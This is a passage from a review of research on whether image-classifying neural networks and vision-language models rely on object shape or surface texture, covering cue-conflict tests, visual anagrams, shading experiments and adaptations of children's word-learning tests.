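Photographs make it hard to control either cue, so Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, ran both kinds of test on much simpler images. Each has 28×28 pixels and contains a square or a circle of random size at a random position. In the 5,000 training images, every square is striped and every circle is dotted, so a network can solve the task with either cue. Kayyam then tested the networks in four conditions:

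- Shape and texture agree, as in training.
- Shape and texture conflict, as in a dotted square.
- The texture fills the whole image and there is no shape.
- The shape has no distinctive texture.

He trained a small CNN, a vision transformer, a multilayer perceptron (an older design without local filters), and a "sparse" CNN in which fewer units are active at once. He trained each network on the task from scratch ten times.

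All the networks were almost perfect when the cues agreed. When the cues conflicted, the networks followed the texture, so their accuracy measured by shape fell sharply. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The sparse CNN used shape more than the ordinary one did, but this advantage disappeared on textured versions of two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

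Unlike the other two tests, this design measures preference and sensitivity in the same networks and on the same two categories. Its training images also favour neither cue. Kayyam concludes that the two methods agree once the images are clean, and that the networks rely more on texture.

The result may reflect the use of stripes and dots more than texture in general. A network can tell stripes from dots using a few pixels from anywhere inside the object, but it has to find the boundary to tell a small circle from a small square. The texture-only images also contain more texture than any training image. Hermann and Lampinen used different artificial shapes and textures and found shape easier to recover from the networks' activity, which suggests that different images could have favoured a different cue.

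Cue strength also matters for photographs. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) describes tests that used altered versions of the 2019 conflict images and kept the same standard ResNet-50 throughout.

| Conflict images | Shape bias | Answers that match either cue |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21% | 66% |
| Background masked | 66% | 66% |
| Background masked, object at half size | 88% | 57% |

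Masking the background turned a clear texture preference into a clear shape preference, while the network matched one of the two cues just as often as before. Tartaglini and colleagues saw a shift in the same direction when they faded the background. A shape bias of 21% therefore describes ResNet-50 on one particular set of images, and other sets with equally good claims to be fair can give the opposite answer. This weakens the 2019 result, and it equally weakens Kayyam's claim that CNNs put texture first in general. (Background texture can't be the explanation for his own conflict result, because his textures were confined to the objects.)

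### Which results really conflict

Several of these findings seem to contradict each other only because the tests measure different things. Kim's and Burgert's groups both tested a standard ResNet-50 and a version trained with what appears to be the same modern recipe, so we can compare the three quantities, although the two groups used separately trained copies of the standard network.

| Quantity | Measure | Standard ResNet-50 | Modern ResNet-50 |
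|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Shape bias, 2019 images | 22% | 21% |
| Sensitivity | Shape images | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Sensitivity | Texture images | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Reliance | Accuracy kept after 6×6 shuffle | 28% | 62% |
| Reliance | Accuracy kept after texture smoothing | 80% | 87% |

The modern training recipe hardly changed which cue the network followed when shape and texture conflicted, but it made the network better at recognising each cue alone and less dependent on either. A network that can recognise an elephant from either its outline or its skin is less affected when one is removed, yet it may still classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. The first row alone therefore doesn't show how the new training changed the network's use of shape and texture.

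For the same reason, a preference for texture on the 2019 images doesn't conflict with Burgert and colleagues' finding that ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy after texture smoothing. Their result shows that the network can recognise objects from 16 easy categories without much of the fine texture in the photographs. This usefully corrects the idea that CNNs use little besides texture. The paper's title suggests that the network has no texture preference, but the result doesn't show that.

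Kim and colleagues also blur the distinction between preference and reliance when they apply Burgert's method to their own collection of networks. Networks trained to use shape moved towards texture on that test, which Kim and colleagues count as a failure of the method. But their predictions were about preference, and the method measures reliance, so its results need not match those predictions.

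Another part of the dispute is about what the word "shape" covers. Burgert and colleagues say that CNNs rely on local shape. In the abstract of his position paper, *Position*, Kayyam attributes most evidence of a shape bias to local fragments and reserves "genuine" shape understanding for the structure of the whole object. They agree that CNNs depend heavily on small contours and parts, but only Burgert and colleagues count these as shape.

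Two disagreements remain after sorting out the definitions. In one, Burgert's and Jiang's groups give opposite answers about which cue CNNs rely on more in photographs of the same 16 categories. To find out why, one could test the same networks on all four alterations, matched in strength by how much they reduce human accuracy, though alterations that are equally strong for people might not be for networks.

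Kayyam and Burgert and colleagues also disagree about causes. Kayyam attributes the texture bias to the architecture of CNNs, whereas Burgert and colleagues think that reliance on a cue depends largely on the training and the task. Kayyam's own results fit his explanation poorly, because the multilayer perceptron, which has no local filters, also did better with texture than with shape. The adversarially trained ResNet-50s also count against it, because they have the same architecture as the standard network but their shape bias reaches 74% on the same conflict images.

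## Whole-object shape and local contours

A network that answers "cat" to the cat with elephant skin is counted as using shape, whether it recognised the whole animal or only an ear. To distinguish these cases, researchers rearrange an object's parts without changing them, or change its edges without moving the parts. Psychologists use the term "configural processing" for sensitivity to how the parts are arranged. Patch shuffling, which cuts a photograph into squares and rearranges them, is a rough test of this sensitivity because the cuts also go through the parts.

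### Scrambled and saw-toothed silhouettes

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) began with pictures that keep an object's outline but change or remove its surface. They scored two CNNs by top-5 accuracy. The table shows the results for the better one, VGG-19.

| Pictures | Correct |
|---|---|
| Glass figurines | 2 of 20 |
| Outline drawings | 2 of 40 |
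| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 8 of 40 |
| Red silhouettes | 9 of 40 |
| Black silhouettes | 20 of 40 |

People named these objects easily. VGG-19 did best on the black silhouettes, roughly in line with what Kubilius and colleagues had found, so it must have used some information from the outlines.

Baker and colleagues suspected from VGG-19's results that it recognised short stretches of contour and ignored how they fit together. One silhouette showed a simplified bear, with mostly straight lines between the main corners of its outline. The network's guesses included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which look nothing like a bear but do have straight edges. It also did better on man-made objects (13 of 20) than on animals (7 of 20). A hammer can be recognised by its claw, whereas many animals have similar parts and differ mainly in their proportions.

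They tested this on six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version they rearranged the parts, which kept most of the short stretches of contour. In the other they made the outline jagged, which changed the contour everywhere but kept the overall form. Ten people saw each version, looking at each picture for one second and writing down what it showed.

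| Silhouettes | People | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 28% | 5 of 6 |
| Saw-toothed outline | 92% | 0 of 6 |

The reversal is striking, but six objects and one network are limited evidence. The scoring also favoured the network, which had five guesses per picture while people had one. People could sometimes work out what the rearranged parts came from. With unlimited time, eight out of ten named the violin, and one participant described "pieces of a broken guitar". Participants also pointed out that the scrambled objects were not real examples of what they had named. VGG-19 can only output labels from its list, so its answer cannot show that a violin is in pieces.

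Another problem with the saw-toothed outlines is that VGG-19 often classified them as poodles, curly-coated retrievers or Scotch terriers, presumably because the teeth look like curly fur. The teeth therefore removed the familiar contours but also added a misleading cue, which makes the test another kind of cue conflict. VGG-19 relied more on the edge than on the overall outline, but it may still have had some information about the outline, so the experiment doesn't establish Baker and colleagues' conclusion that such networks have no access to global shape.

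### Frankenstein animals

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half of each one left to right and rejoined the halves. A bear that faces left then has its front legs under its rump. They called these figures "Frankensteins". Unlike the scrambled violin, a Frankenstein is still a single figure, and its outline has no teeth that could be mistaken for fur. Its snout, ears and paws are intact, and only the relation between the two halves is wrong.

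The researchers concluded that people are sensitive to how an object's parts are arranged and that the CNNs they tested are not. The images' unfamiliarity is less likely to explain the result here than in the earlier tests, because the intact animals were silhouettes too. A network that depended on the whole figure should do worse when the halves don't match.

A conference abstract, *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase*, describes the same contrast in terms of frequencies. An outline can be broken down into slow bends (low frequencies), which give an animal its overall form, and fast bends (high frequencies), which add small details. People are much more sensitive to the slow bends. The researchers then had 68 people classify silhouettes whose fast bends had been removed or randomised, and compared them with ResNet-50 and two transformers.

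Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, point out that flipping half of a symmetrical shape has no effect, and that plain silhouettes can hide small differences in arrangement. The answers are also hard to interpret. A Frankenstein bear still has a bear's head, so "bear" is arguably the best label for it. A network that answers "bear" may have registered that the legs are the wrong way round, but the test would not show it.

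### Visual anagrams

A better test would give each arrangement its own correct answer. Doshi and colleagues did this with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures in which the same 16 squares form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. They made them with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time, guided by a written description. Each step went as follows:

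- The model worked out how to make the current image look more like a wolf.
- The researchers rearranged the 16 squares, and the model worked out how to make that version look more like an elephant.
- They put the second correction back into the original order, added it to the first, and applied the result to the image.

After many steps, every square fits both animals. All the descriptions specified a painting in simple black paint on a grey background, so the surface varies little between pictures.

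The set has 72 pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. An observer gets credit for a pair only by naming both animals correctly:

$$\text{Configural Shape Score} = \frac{\text{pairs with both animals correct}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Guessing among nine categories would get both pictures right about 1.2% of the time (1/9 × 1/9). An observer who ignored the order of the squares would score zero, because the two pictures would look identical and get the same answer, which cannot be right for both. Unlike shape bias, the score cannot rise just because a network gets worse at recognising textures.

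| Network | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images paired with text | 78% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled photographs | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | 17% |
| BagNet-33 | Labelled photographs | 6% |

The best of the 86 networks came close to the human score, so the conclusion from silhouettes that networks do not use the arrangement of parts does not hold for all newer networks. People saw each picture for 750 ms, compared with 200 ms in the original cue-conflict experiment.

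The most informative comparison is between the two versions of ViT-B/16, which share a basic design and have almost the same ImageNet accuracy (75% for the SigLIP version and 76% for the other). The SigLIP version scores 78% on the anagrams, while the other scores 24%. A vision transformer's ability to link distant patches is evidently not enough to make it use their arrangement.

Some of the gap may come from style rather than arrangement. The anagrams are paintings, and training on images and text from the web probably includes many more paintings than training on labelled photographs. ResNet-50 might do badly on any animal painted in black. Testing it on ordinary paintings in the same style, made without the anagram constraint, would show how much of its low score comes from the style.

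When the squares change places, new edges meet at the seams, and a network might recognise the animal from these small junctions. BagNets help to rule out this explanation. A BagNet-33 uses patches of 33×33 pixels, many of which straddle a seam, yet it named both animals in only four of the 72 pairs. But each square is 64 pixels wide, so a trunk or an ear may span two neighbouring squares, and a network could recognise it there without using the whole elephant. A high score therefore shows sensitivity to arrangement over a wider area than a BagNet patch covers, though not necessarily over the entire animal.

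### Shape bias does not measure this ability

Across the 86 networks, shape bias and the anagram score had a correlation of 0.64, so networks with a stronger shape bias tend to use arrangement more. However, Doshi and colleagues found that three training methods designed to increase shape bias hardly changed the anagram score: training on stylised images, adversarial training, and a method that keeps only the most active units in each layer.

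An earlier measure from the same group led to a similar conclusion. In *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) compared a network's internal activity for a photograph and for altered versions of it. Moving, rotating or resizing an object preserves its shape, so the activity should stay similar, whereas scrambling the image should change the activity. Their index is the average similarity after the shape-preserving changes minus the similarity after scrambling, and the ideal score is 1.

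| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Configural index |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.21 | 0.242 |
| Training on stylised images | 0.81 | 0.250 |

Stylised training nearly quadrupled the shape bias but left the index almost unchanged. However, a network scores lower on the index when its activity changes after a rotation, even if it detects the arrangement of parts perfectly well. The anagram score doesn't have this problem, so the agreement between the two measures is more convincing than the index alone.

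Both results fit Wen and colleagues' finding that a network trained on stylised images was most sensitive to the area around an owl's eye.

### Where the arrangement is registered

DINOv2 divides an image into a 16×16 grid of patches and exchanges information between them. To find out how it recognises anagrams, Doshi and colleagues restricted this exchange at one stage of the network at a time. Limiting each patch to information from patches within one or two steps lowered the anagram score sharply, most of all in the middle layers. The score hardly changed when each patch could draw only on patches further away. They conclude that exchange over longer distances is both necessary and sufficient for recognising anagrams.

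But at most 12 of the other 255 patches lie within two steps of any given patch. Restricting a patch to these near neighbours therefore removes almost all the others, while the other restriction removes very few, so we would expect a difference even if distance did not matter. Limiting each patch to 12 others chosen at random would be a fairer comparison. Still, the restriction to near neighbours disturbed the supervised ViT-B/16 less, which suggests that the two networks do use distant patches differently.

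The group also compared the activity that different pictures produce. Some pairs of pictures had the same squares but showed different animals, and others had different squares but showed the same animal. In EVA-CLIP, a large transformer trained with text, the early layers responded similarly to pictures with the same squares. By the last layers, only the animal mattered. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same squares stayed more alike all the way to the last layer. Its low anagram score therefore doesn't come only from the readout, since the squares also dominate its representation. (Information about the animal could still be there in a weaker form that a trained classifier could pick up.)

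### Shapes hidden in scenes

IllusionBench is a set of 6,874 pictures that combine 16 abstract shapes with 11 kinds of scene, with the elements of each scene arranged to form the larger shape. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) used it to test a ResNet-50 whose early training images were blurred, low in contrast and weak in colour, as a baby's vision is. They measured how often each model's answer matched the shape (shape recall) and how often it matched the scene (scene recall).

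| Model | Shape recall |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, developmental training | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21% |
| ViT-L | 17% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 15% |
| ResNet-50, stylised training | 14% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 9% |

Developmental training also reduced scene recall to 20%, compared with about 60% for other models. The scores for Gemini, ChatGPT and Llama come from versions that have since been replaced, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do. Their low scores are still surprising for their time, because Lu and colleagues told these models to look for the shape.

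The network that reached 36% was the variant the researchers had tuned for the highest shape bias. A variant given a milder form of the same training reached only 16%, barely above the network trained on stylised images.

Lu's group also plotted the networks' internal activity with t-SNE, which maps images in two dimensions so that those with similar activity tend to lie close together. The developmentally trained networks grouped the pictures by hidden shape, while the ordinary ResNet-50, CLIP and the ResNet-50 trained on stylised images grouped them mainly by scene. The researchers take this as a sign that stylised training does not produce genuine configural processing, an interpretation that fits the anagram results.

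The map shows which property most influences a network's activity, but a weaker property may not be visible in it. Grouping by scene isn't a mistake, since the scene fills the picture and a person asked to sort these pictures into piles might well do the same.

The 36% also has a simpler possible explanation. Large shapes hidden in a detailed scene often become easier to see when you squint, because blurring removes the detail. A network trained on blurred, low-contrast images may be less affected by that detail, without being any better at relating separate parts to each other. Testing the ordinary ResNet-50 on blurred versions of the pictures would help to check this. If its shape recall rose to a similar level, blur would account for most of the advantage.

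### Shading and three-dimensional form

Outlines and arrangements of squares are flat, but real objects also reveal their form through shading and the shadows one part casts on another. Silhouettes filled with a texture lose both. It is hard to replace the texture in a photograph while keeping its shading, so Cutler and colleagues used 3D computer models. They rendered 100 models from 12 directions in each of 100 textures, giving 120,000 combinations, and produced versions with and without shading.

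The five networks tested were a ViT, a SWIN (a transformer that exchanges information only within local windows) and three ResNet-50s: one with ordinary training, one trained partly on stylised images and one trained partly on blurred images. The table gives the average across all five.

| | Outline only | With shading |
|---|---|---|
| People naming the shape | 87% | 92% |
| Networks naming the shape | 35% | 46% |
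| Networks naming the texture | 27% | 19% |

People's advantage in naming the shape shrank from 52 percentage points to 46. The networks' average shape bias rose from 56% without shading to 70% with it, so they named the shape more often than the texture in both cases. Images that leave out shading therefore make networks look more dependent on texture than they are when shown a solid object.

The comparison is uneven, because the students had instructions to name the shape and the networks had none. Cutler and colleagues reply that people would win even if every texture answer from a network counted as a shape answer. That is true of these scores, but it doesn't show that the networks lacked the information. When the researchers retrained only the last layer of the ViT to name shapes, its accuracy on shaded images rose from 62% to more than 95%. The features it needed were already there,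 and the readout had not been using them for this task. (The ViT practised on the same 100 models that appeared in the test, so it might do less well on new ones.)

The researchers also compared usual views, in which an object faces the viewer or appears in profile, with unusual views, in which it faces away. They had 131 students name the shapes.

| People | Usual views | Unusual views |
|---|---|---|
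| Outline only | 95% | 85% |
| With shading | 95% | 94% |

Shading helped people only with the unusual views. All five networks gained more from it on usual views, by an average of 12 points compared with 8 on unusual ones. The researchers infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, which matters most when its outline is uninformative. They argue that networks treat shading as another surface pattern, which helps most when the image resembles their training photographs.

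This may be right about people, since earlier research on human vision supports it. But the difference in gains is weaker evidence than it seems, because people already recognised 95% of the usual views from the outline alone, so shading could hardly improve their accuracy on those views. The networks' accuracy could have risen substantially in both conditions. A shorter exposure that lowered people's accuracy on usual views to, say, 70% would show whether the human pattern persists.

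Another possible explanation is that the networks gain more from the front view because they recognise individual parts of the object. From the front, shading reveals an elephant's ears and trunk inside the outline, whereas from behind it may show only a rounded back. A network that recognised those parts would be using local shape, which differs from both recovering the object's full form and treating shading as texture.

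In one version of the retrained ViT, the researchers adjusted only the last layer, using shaded images of usual views, and left the underlying representation unchanged. Shading then improved accuracy by 12.2 points on usual views and 14.5 on unusual ones, so the larger gain was now on unusual views, as it is for people. Because adjusting the last layer alone can reverse the pattern, we can't use the pattern to determine whether the representation contains three-dimensional form.

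When the researchers instead let all of the ViT's weights change, again training only on usual views, it recognised 97% of the unshaded unusual views, more than people did. The ViT may have learned outlines rather than three-dimensional form, because with a level camera, an object's outline from behind is close to a mirror image of its outline from the front. Testing it on 3D object models it had never seen would be more informative, as would testing it on images with the shading reversed, so that raised parts look hollow. Reversed shading keeps the light and dark patches but gives the wrong form, so it should hurt an observer who uses shading to recover form more than one who recognises objects by their outlines.

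## Tests with unfamiliar objects

Whether someone calls the cat with elephant skin a cat depends partly on what they have learned about cats and elephants. Developmental psychologists have an older test that avoids this by using objects and names that are new to everyone. An experimenter shows a child a strange object, gives it a made-up name, and asks which other objects have the same name.

### "Is this a dax?"

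Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones published the original experiment in 1988. They tested 2-year-olds, 3-year-olds and adults, according to a grant summary on Grantome. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes the procedure. The experimenter put a blue wooden U, about two inches across, in front of the child and said it was a "dax". Seven more objects followed:

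- Some had the same shape as the dax but were larger or smaller.
- Some had the same size but were made of cloth or sponge.
- Some had the same size and material but a different shape.

The experimenter asked whether each object was a dax, or held up two objects and asked which one was a dax. Children mostly extended the name to objects of the same shape and ignored differences in size and material. According to Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, children do this systematically from about age two.

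Kucker and colleagues, who include Linda Smith, concede that the original study was too small by today's standards, but they consider the finding robust after 30 years of further experiments. In one of these, reported in *Relation between dimensional distinctiveness and comparison format*, preschool children preferred shape to texture most strongly when both were highly distinctive.

Nothing about the objects themselves forces an observer to choose by shape. van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012), in *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)*, gave a similar test to a border collie that already knew the names of dozens of objects. He extended "dax" by size in all ten trials, and after living with the object for over a month he tended to go by texture. (This was a single dog, and he picked things up with his mouth.)

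Children's preference for shape also depends on what they are asked to do and on the kind of object. Smith and Heise (1992), in *Perceptual Similarity and Conceptual Structure*, report that when children sorted the same kinds of objects without hearing a new name, they paid no more attention to shape than to size or texture. Three-year-olds usually accepted an object of a different texture as a dax, but when the experimenters stuck toy eyes on all the objects, an object had to match in both shape and texture. Children apparently expect texture to matter more for animals. The cat with elephant skin also has eyes, so a child who took it for a new kind of animal might well use both its skin and its outline.

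Smith and Heise explain these shifts as changes in how much weight each property gets. If two objects differ by $x_k$ on property $k$, and that property has weight $w_k$, the distance between them is

$$d = \sum_k w_k x_k$$

where the weights add up to 1. The similarity is $e^{-d}$, so it shrinks as the distance grows. Suppose one object has the dax's shape but differs from it by 3 in texture, and another has the dax's texture but differs by 2 in shape.

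| Weights | Distance to shape match | Distance to texture match | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 0.5, texture 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Texture |
| Shape 0.8, texture 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | Shape |

The objects are the same in both rows, but the choice changes. On this account, a new name or a pair of eyes changes the weight given to each cue.

### The same test for a network

To give a network this test, researchers use three images: an anchor (the "dax"), a shape match and a texture match. They feed in each image separately and record the activity in a late layer, usually the last one before the readout. This turns each image into a list of numbers, one for each unit in the layer. The researchers then measure how alike two lists are by their cosine similarity:

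$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The value is 1 when the two lists are proportional to each other and 0 when no unit is active in both. For a layer with only three units, the activity might be:

- anchor: (2, 2, 1)
- shape match: (2, 1, 2)
- texture match: (4, 0, 3)

The similarities to the anchor are then

$$\text{shape match: }\frac{4+2+2}{3\times 3} \approx 0.89 \qquad \text{texture match: }\frac{8+0+3}{3\times 5} \approx 0.73$$

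The shape match is nearer, so this counts as a shape choice. The network's shape bias is the share of all triples in which it chooses shape.

Every answer is one of the two options, so researchers don't have to discard any trials. They can also test untrained networks, which haven't learned any categories. But a narrow margin counts as much as a wide one, and a network that responds to neither cue is still assigned one of the options on each trial, which pulls its score towards 50%.

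The test also has no equivalent of the name "dax", which seems to direct children's attention to shape. Every unit counts equally. In this respect the test is more like asking children to sort the objects freely, which they did without favouring shape.

### Shape against colour

*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports this kind of test on Inception, a CNN from the same family as GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet. The test set shape against colour, rather than shape against texture. One set of images, from Linda Smith's laboratory, had 50 triples, made by photographing ten groups of objects on five backgrounds each. The other had 30 triples of unusual objects found through a web search. In one of these, the anchor was a silver tuning fork, the shape match a black tuning fork, and the colour match a silver guitar capo.

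Inception chose the shape match in 68% of the laboratory triples and 97% of the web triples. These results are consistent with the texture preference that Geirhos and colleagues later found, because a network can favour texture over shape and shape over colour.

Ritter and colleagues then trained the same design 15 times from different random starting weights. The table gives the average share of shape choices, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

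| Images | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory objects | 45% (8) | 63% (5) |
| Web objects | 59% (7) | 96% (4) |

The runs had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, and the small differences in accuracy did not predict the differences in shape bias. Ritter and colleagues call the variation between runs large and conclude that networks with identical designs can reach qualitatively different solutions.

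That conclusion seems too strong. A standard deviation of 5 percentage points on 50 triples is about two and a half triples, and 4 points on 30 triples is about one. A few triples in which the two matches were almost equally close to the anchor could produce this spread. The results do show that a difference of a few points between two networks may come from their random starting weights rather than their designs.

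To include names in the test, the researchers added a second network, a Matching Network, which takes Inception's activity as input and learns to label a new image from one labelled example of each category. Its shape bias was 70% on the laboratory objects and 100% on the web objects, close to Inception's. Learning to use names did not noticeably change the preference for shape, but all the training categories came from ImageNet, so that training would not have taught the network to treat shape differently.

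### A shape bias from a dozen examples

ImageNet has over a million photographs, whereas children develop a shape bias when they know only 50 to 100 names for objects. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) therefore looked for the smallest training set that would give a neural network this bias. They based their experiment on a 2002 study in which Linda Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds four made-up names over seven weeks. Objects with the same name always had the same shape but differed in colour and material. By the end, the children extended new names by shape, while children who had not had the lessons did not.

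Feinman and Lake began with a very simple network. Its input was 60 ones and zeros, 20 each for an object's shape, colour and texture, and it had one hidden layer of 30 units. As in the lessons for children, only shape predicted the name. They then gave the network two tests:

- **Familiar name:** The anchor is an object from training, and the network has to match it with a new object of the same shape.
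- **New name:** The anchor's shape, colour and texture are all new, so knowing the training categories is no help.

Each test offered a shape match, a colour match and a texture match, so guessing would pick shape 33% of the time. Before training, the network chose shape in 35% of the new-name trials. After training on 12 objects, three from each of four categories, it chose shape in 80%, so it had learned something general about which inputs matter for names.

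This was easy to learn, because the researchers had already separated shape from the other properties in the input. A small CNN that had to find the shape in an image needed more data. It saw coloured polygons on a white background, and reached 75% with six examples of each of eight categories. (Texture went into a separate input channel, because with texture drawn on the polygons, even an untrained network favoured shape.)

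Both networks learned to favour shape because the labels followed shape. When Feinman and Lake made the labels follow colour instead, the same CNN developed a colour bias, and it needed only three examples of each of two categories to reach 73%. They point out that a single pixel is enough to identify an object's colour, whereas finding its shape takes much more processing. The colour result is better evidence of the CNN's starting tendencies than the shape result, because it shows which rule the network learns more easily. It also fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that colour was easier than shape to recover from networks' activity when both predicted the label.

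In children, the shape bias tends to appear around the time they start learning nouns faster. Feinman and Lake found a similar pattern in 20 CNNs that learned names for shapes, colours and textures together. Networks whose shape choices increased more also learned more object names, with a correlation of 0.76. But a network that learns quickly for any reason would improve at both, so the correlation doesn't show that the shape bias speeds up word learning.

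### Shape against texture

Tartaglini and colleagues applied the three-image test to the stylised images from 2019. They used each of the 1,200 conflict images as an anchor in 28 triples, for a total of 33,600. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose the shape match in 2% of the triples, compared with about 20% in the naming test by Geirhos and colleagues. The score may have been so low because the texture match covered the whole image, including the background.

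After the researchers faded the background to white, ResNet-50 slightly preferred shape. A vision transformer, CLIP, and a CNN trained on head-camera video from one young child preferred it more strongly, all scoring between 70% and 80%. The supervised networks showed much the same pattern when naming the category, so the change in the images probably matters more here than the change of task.

But an untrained ResNet-50 also strongly preferred shape, which suggests that part of the effect doesn't depend on training. Each shape match came from the same source photograph as the anchor, so their outlines overlapped pixel for pixel. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions. The scores varied more, but every network still chose shape more than half the time.

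The last experiment used 256 new images, which combined 16 simple shapes with 16 textures. Each image has 15 possible shape matches and 15 possible texture matches, giving 57,600 triples of an image, a shape match and a texture match. With the objects in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 chose the shape match about 50% of the time, so overlap no longer gave shape an advantage. ResNet-50 and the vision transformer chose shape more often after ImageNet training, and CLIP also chose shape more often than an untrained transformer.

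This comparison with untrained networks is the study's best evidence that training makes networks more sensitive to shape, even for objects unlike those they were trained on. It is weaker evidence that trained networks prefer shape overall, because most chose shape less often as the objects got larger, and some preferred texture at the largest sizes. A larger object shows more of its texture, so the balance between the cues changes with its size.

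### Categories learned from a prompt

A vision-language model can take the children's test almost unchanged, because an experimenter can introduce a new name in the prompt. The model's weights stay the same, so any learning happens while it processes the prompt. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, all since replaced by newer models. They photographed ten toy shapes in four colours from several angles and used them in three tasks:

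- **One category:** The model sees three objects of the same shape and colour, all with one made-up name. It then has to say whether the name also applies to an object that matches only in shape or only in colour.
- **Two categories:** A green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep". The model has to name a yellow cube.
- **Odd one out:** Most of the objects are, say, green cubes, but one has a different shape and one a different colour. The model picks the one that doesn't belong, and no made-up names appear.

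The models generally favoured shape over colour. In the two naming tasks, this preference was stronger with photographs than with written descriptions such as "a red cube". In the odd-one-out task, Gemini's preference was also stronger with photographs, but Claude's was stronger with descriptions. GPT-4o mini's also seemed stronger with descriptions, though the difference was not statistically significant.

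The order of the description also affected the models, which relied more on shape when it mentioned shape before colour than when it mentioned colour first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may use the order as a cue to importance, since people tend to mention important things first. A text version of the test therefore partly measures how a model interprets the sentence.

The one-category results are the least reliable. Claude and GPT-4o mini refused to extend the name at all in some of the text versions, and Allen and colleagues call Gemini's detailed results noisy and inconsistent. The objects were also more familiar than the odd wooden U called a "dax" in the original experiment. The models had already learned the words "cube" and "sphere", so they may have treated "dax" as another word for "cube", whereas a child has no familiar category for the wooden U. Photographs of irregular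 shapes without common names would match the original experiment better.

### Naming a category and extending a name

A network that answers "elephant" when shown a cat with elephant skin may have learned in training that skin helps to identify elephants. It has learned no such association for a new name such as "dax". If the only example of a dax is a blue wooden U, the name could equally well mean things of that shape or things made of that material.

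People also seem to treat the two tasks differently. Kucker and colleagues conclude that both children and adults attend to shape more when they extend the name of a new category than when the category is well known. They describe the shape bias as a first guess about what a name means, which people refine as they learn more about the category. A network could likewise rely on shape for new objects and still classify elephants by the texture of their skin.

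Extending a new name to other objects is therefore closer to a test of inductive bias in Mitchell's sense, but a trained network may have acquired its bias during training. Feinman and Lake produced a preference for shape or colour by changing the labels, and the lessons for 17-month-olds show that children's biases can also come from experience. Training a network from scratch on data that favours neither cue, as Hermann and Lampinen did, avoids this problem.

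## Vision-language models and graded conflicts

A ResNet-50 takes only an image and returns probabilities for a fixed list of categories, so researchers cannot tell it which cue to use. A vision-language model also takes a prompt, so researchers can show it the cat with elephant skin and ask about the shape, the texture, or simply what the picture shows.

Most of these models have three parts. An image encoder, often CLIP's, turns the picture into lists of numbers. A connector converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model combines them with the prompt and writes a reply. The readout is therefore a whole language model instead of a single layer. Its answer depends on the wording of the question as well as the image, and it may refuse to answer, or may describe the picture without naming any of the 16 categories.

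### The 2019 images with a question attached

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested 23 vision-language models on the original conflict images in two ways. For question answering, they listed the 16 categories with a letter for each, asked "Which option best describes the image?", and requested only the letter. For captioning, they asked for a short description, then used a separate text model to find the category closest in meaning.

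The two methods gave similar results. Among the 19 models that followed the letter instruction, the average shape bias was 61.6% with letters and 63.9% with captions. But captions matched one of the two cues for only 71% of images, compared with 79% for letters, because many captions mentioned no object on the list. The text model still had to assign these vague captions to a category. For GPT-4V, OpenAI's model at the time, 60% of the captions were vague, and leaving them out raises its shape bias from 54% to 63%.

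The table shows results from question answering for five of the models. CLIP has no language model to write a reply, so for each image it picks the category name whose list of numbers is most similar to the image's. (The match scores follow from the shape bias and accuracy that Gavrikov and colleagues report. The human figures come from the original experiment.)

| Observer | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match |
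|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22% | 15% | 52% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 21% | 15% | 57% |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 60% | 50% | 34% |
| GPT-4V | 48% | 33% | 36% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 59% | 49% | 34% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64% | 53% | 30% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68% | 61% | 28% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | 74% | 53% | 19% |
| People | 96% | 78% | 3% |

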